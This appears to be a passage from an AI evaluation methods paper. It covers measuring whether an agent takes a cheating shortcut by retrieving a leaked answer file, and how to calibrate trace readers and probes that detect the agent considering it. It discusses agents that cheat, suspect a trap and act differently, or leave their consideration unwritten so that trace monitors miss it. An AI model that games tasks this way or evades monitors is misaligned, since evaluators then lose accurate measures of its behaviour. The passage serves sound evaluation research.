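If uptake rises after the cue, the agent may have taken the cue as permission. Suppose an agent considers B in every run, and the cue makes it five times as willing to use B. Its uptake could rise from 2% to 10% and from 12% to 60%, the same results as for the agent that considers B in only 20% of runs. Equal ratios therefore do not show that the cue was neutral.

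The traces can help distinguish the two explanations. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the trace reader should flag about 18% of the original runs if the agent considers B in a fifth of them, and 70% if it always considers B. A flag rate of 20% would favour the first explanation, unless the trace reader's sensitivity is only about 20%. Mehta's results make such a low sensitivity hard to rule out, so a probe that can detect unwritten consideration would be most valuable in this case.

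An evaluator comparing traces from different versions should calibrate the trace reader separately for each version. Suppose a cue raises noticing from 30% to 40% of runs but makes the agent more guarded, so that the trace reader's sensitivity falls from 70% to 40%. If the evaluator assumes 70% throughout, noticing appears to fall from 30% to about 22%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. When two models shared one calibration, the corrected estimates ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each group. A low value makes any correction unstable, and a large difference between the groups is a reason not to share a calibration.

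If the agent takes B in only 2% of runs in all four versions, and succeeds at B when instructed to take it, this suggests restraint. But the agent may have ignored the cue or suspected a trap, or an aversion to cheating may have kept it from thinking of B until the cue. Frequent signs of B in the traces of the original runs would suggest that the agent was showing restraint from the start.

If uptake rises only when A is closed, the agent may treat B as a last resort, or it may have ignored the cue and thought of B only after losing A. Traces and probes from runs with A open can help distinguish these cases, because only an agent that treats B as a last resort should often notice B in those runs.

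An agent that fails even when told to use B may be unable to do so or may be refusing. Its action log can show whether it tried. If it didn't, the evaluator can ask it to retrieve a harmless file with the same format and permissions as the answer file. If it succeeds, it could probably have used B. An agent that uses B successfully only because the instruction gives the answer file's location may still have been unable to find the file by itself.

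Unequal ratios can mean that closing A changed what the agent noticed, but they may also arise because the agent suspects a trap when A is closed and leaked answers are mentioned. Suppose uptake with A open is 2% without the mention and 10% with it, and uptake with A closed is 12% without the mention and 15% with it. The calculation gives a consideration probability of 80% with A closed (12/15). The true figure could still be 20% (12/60) if suspicion had reduced uptake with the mention from 60% to 15%.

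The evaluator can fit the results to one hidden-variable model, in which considering B affects uptake, traces and probe readings, and each measurement has its own error rates. If uptake rises from 2% to 10% after the cue, the implied probability that the agent considered B is 20%. The trace reader's corrected estimate for all 1,000 runs is about 25%, which is compatible with 20% given the uncertainty in both. If uptake instead stays at 2%, the implied probability is 100%, and the two estimates agree only if the trace reader's sensitivity is about 20%. Otherwise, the cue probably did not work as intended, and neither measurement would support the average of 25% and 100%. Reporting both estimates with their assumptions would be better.
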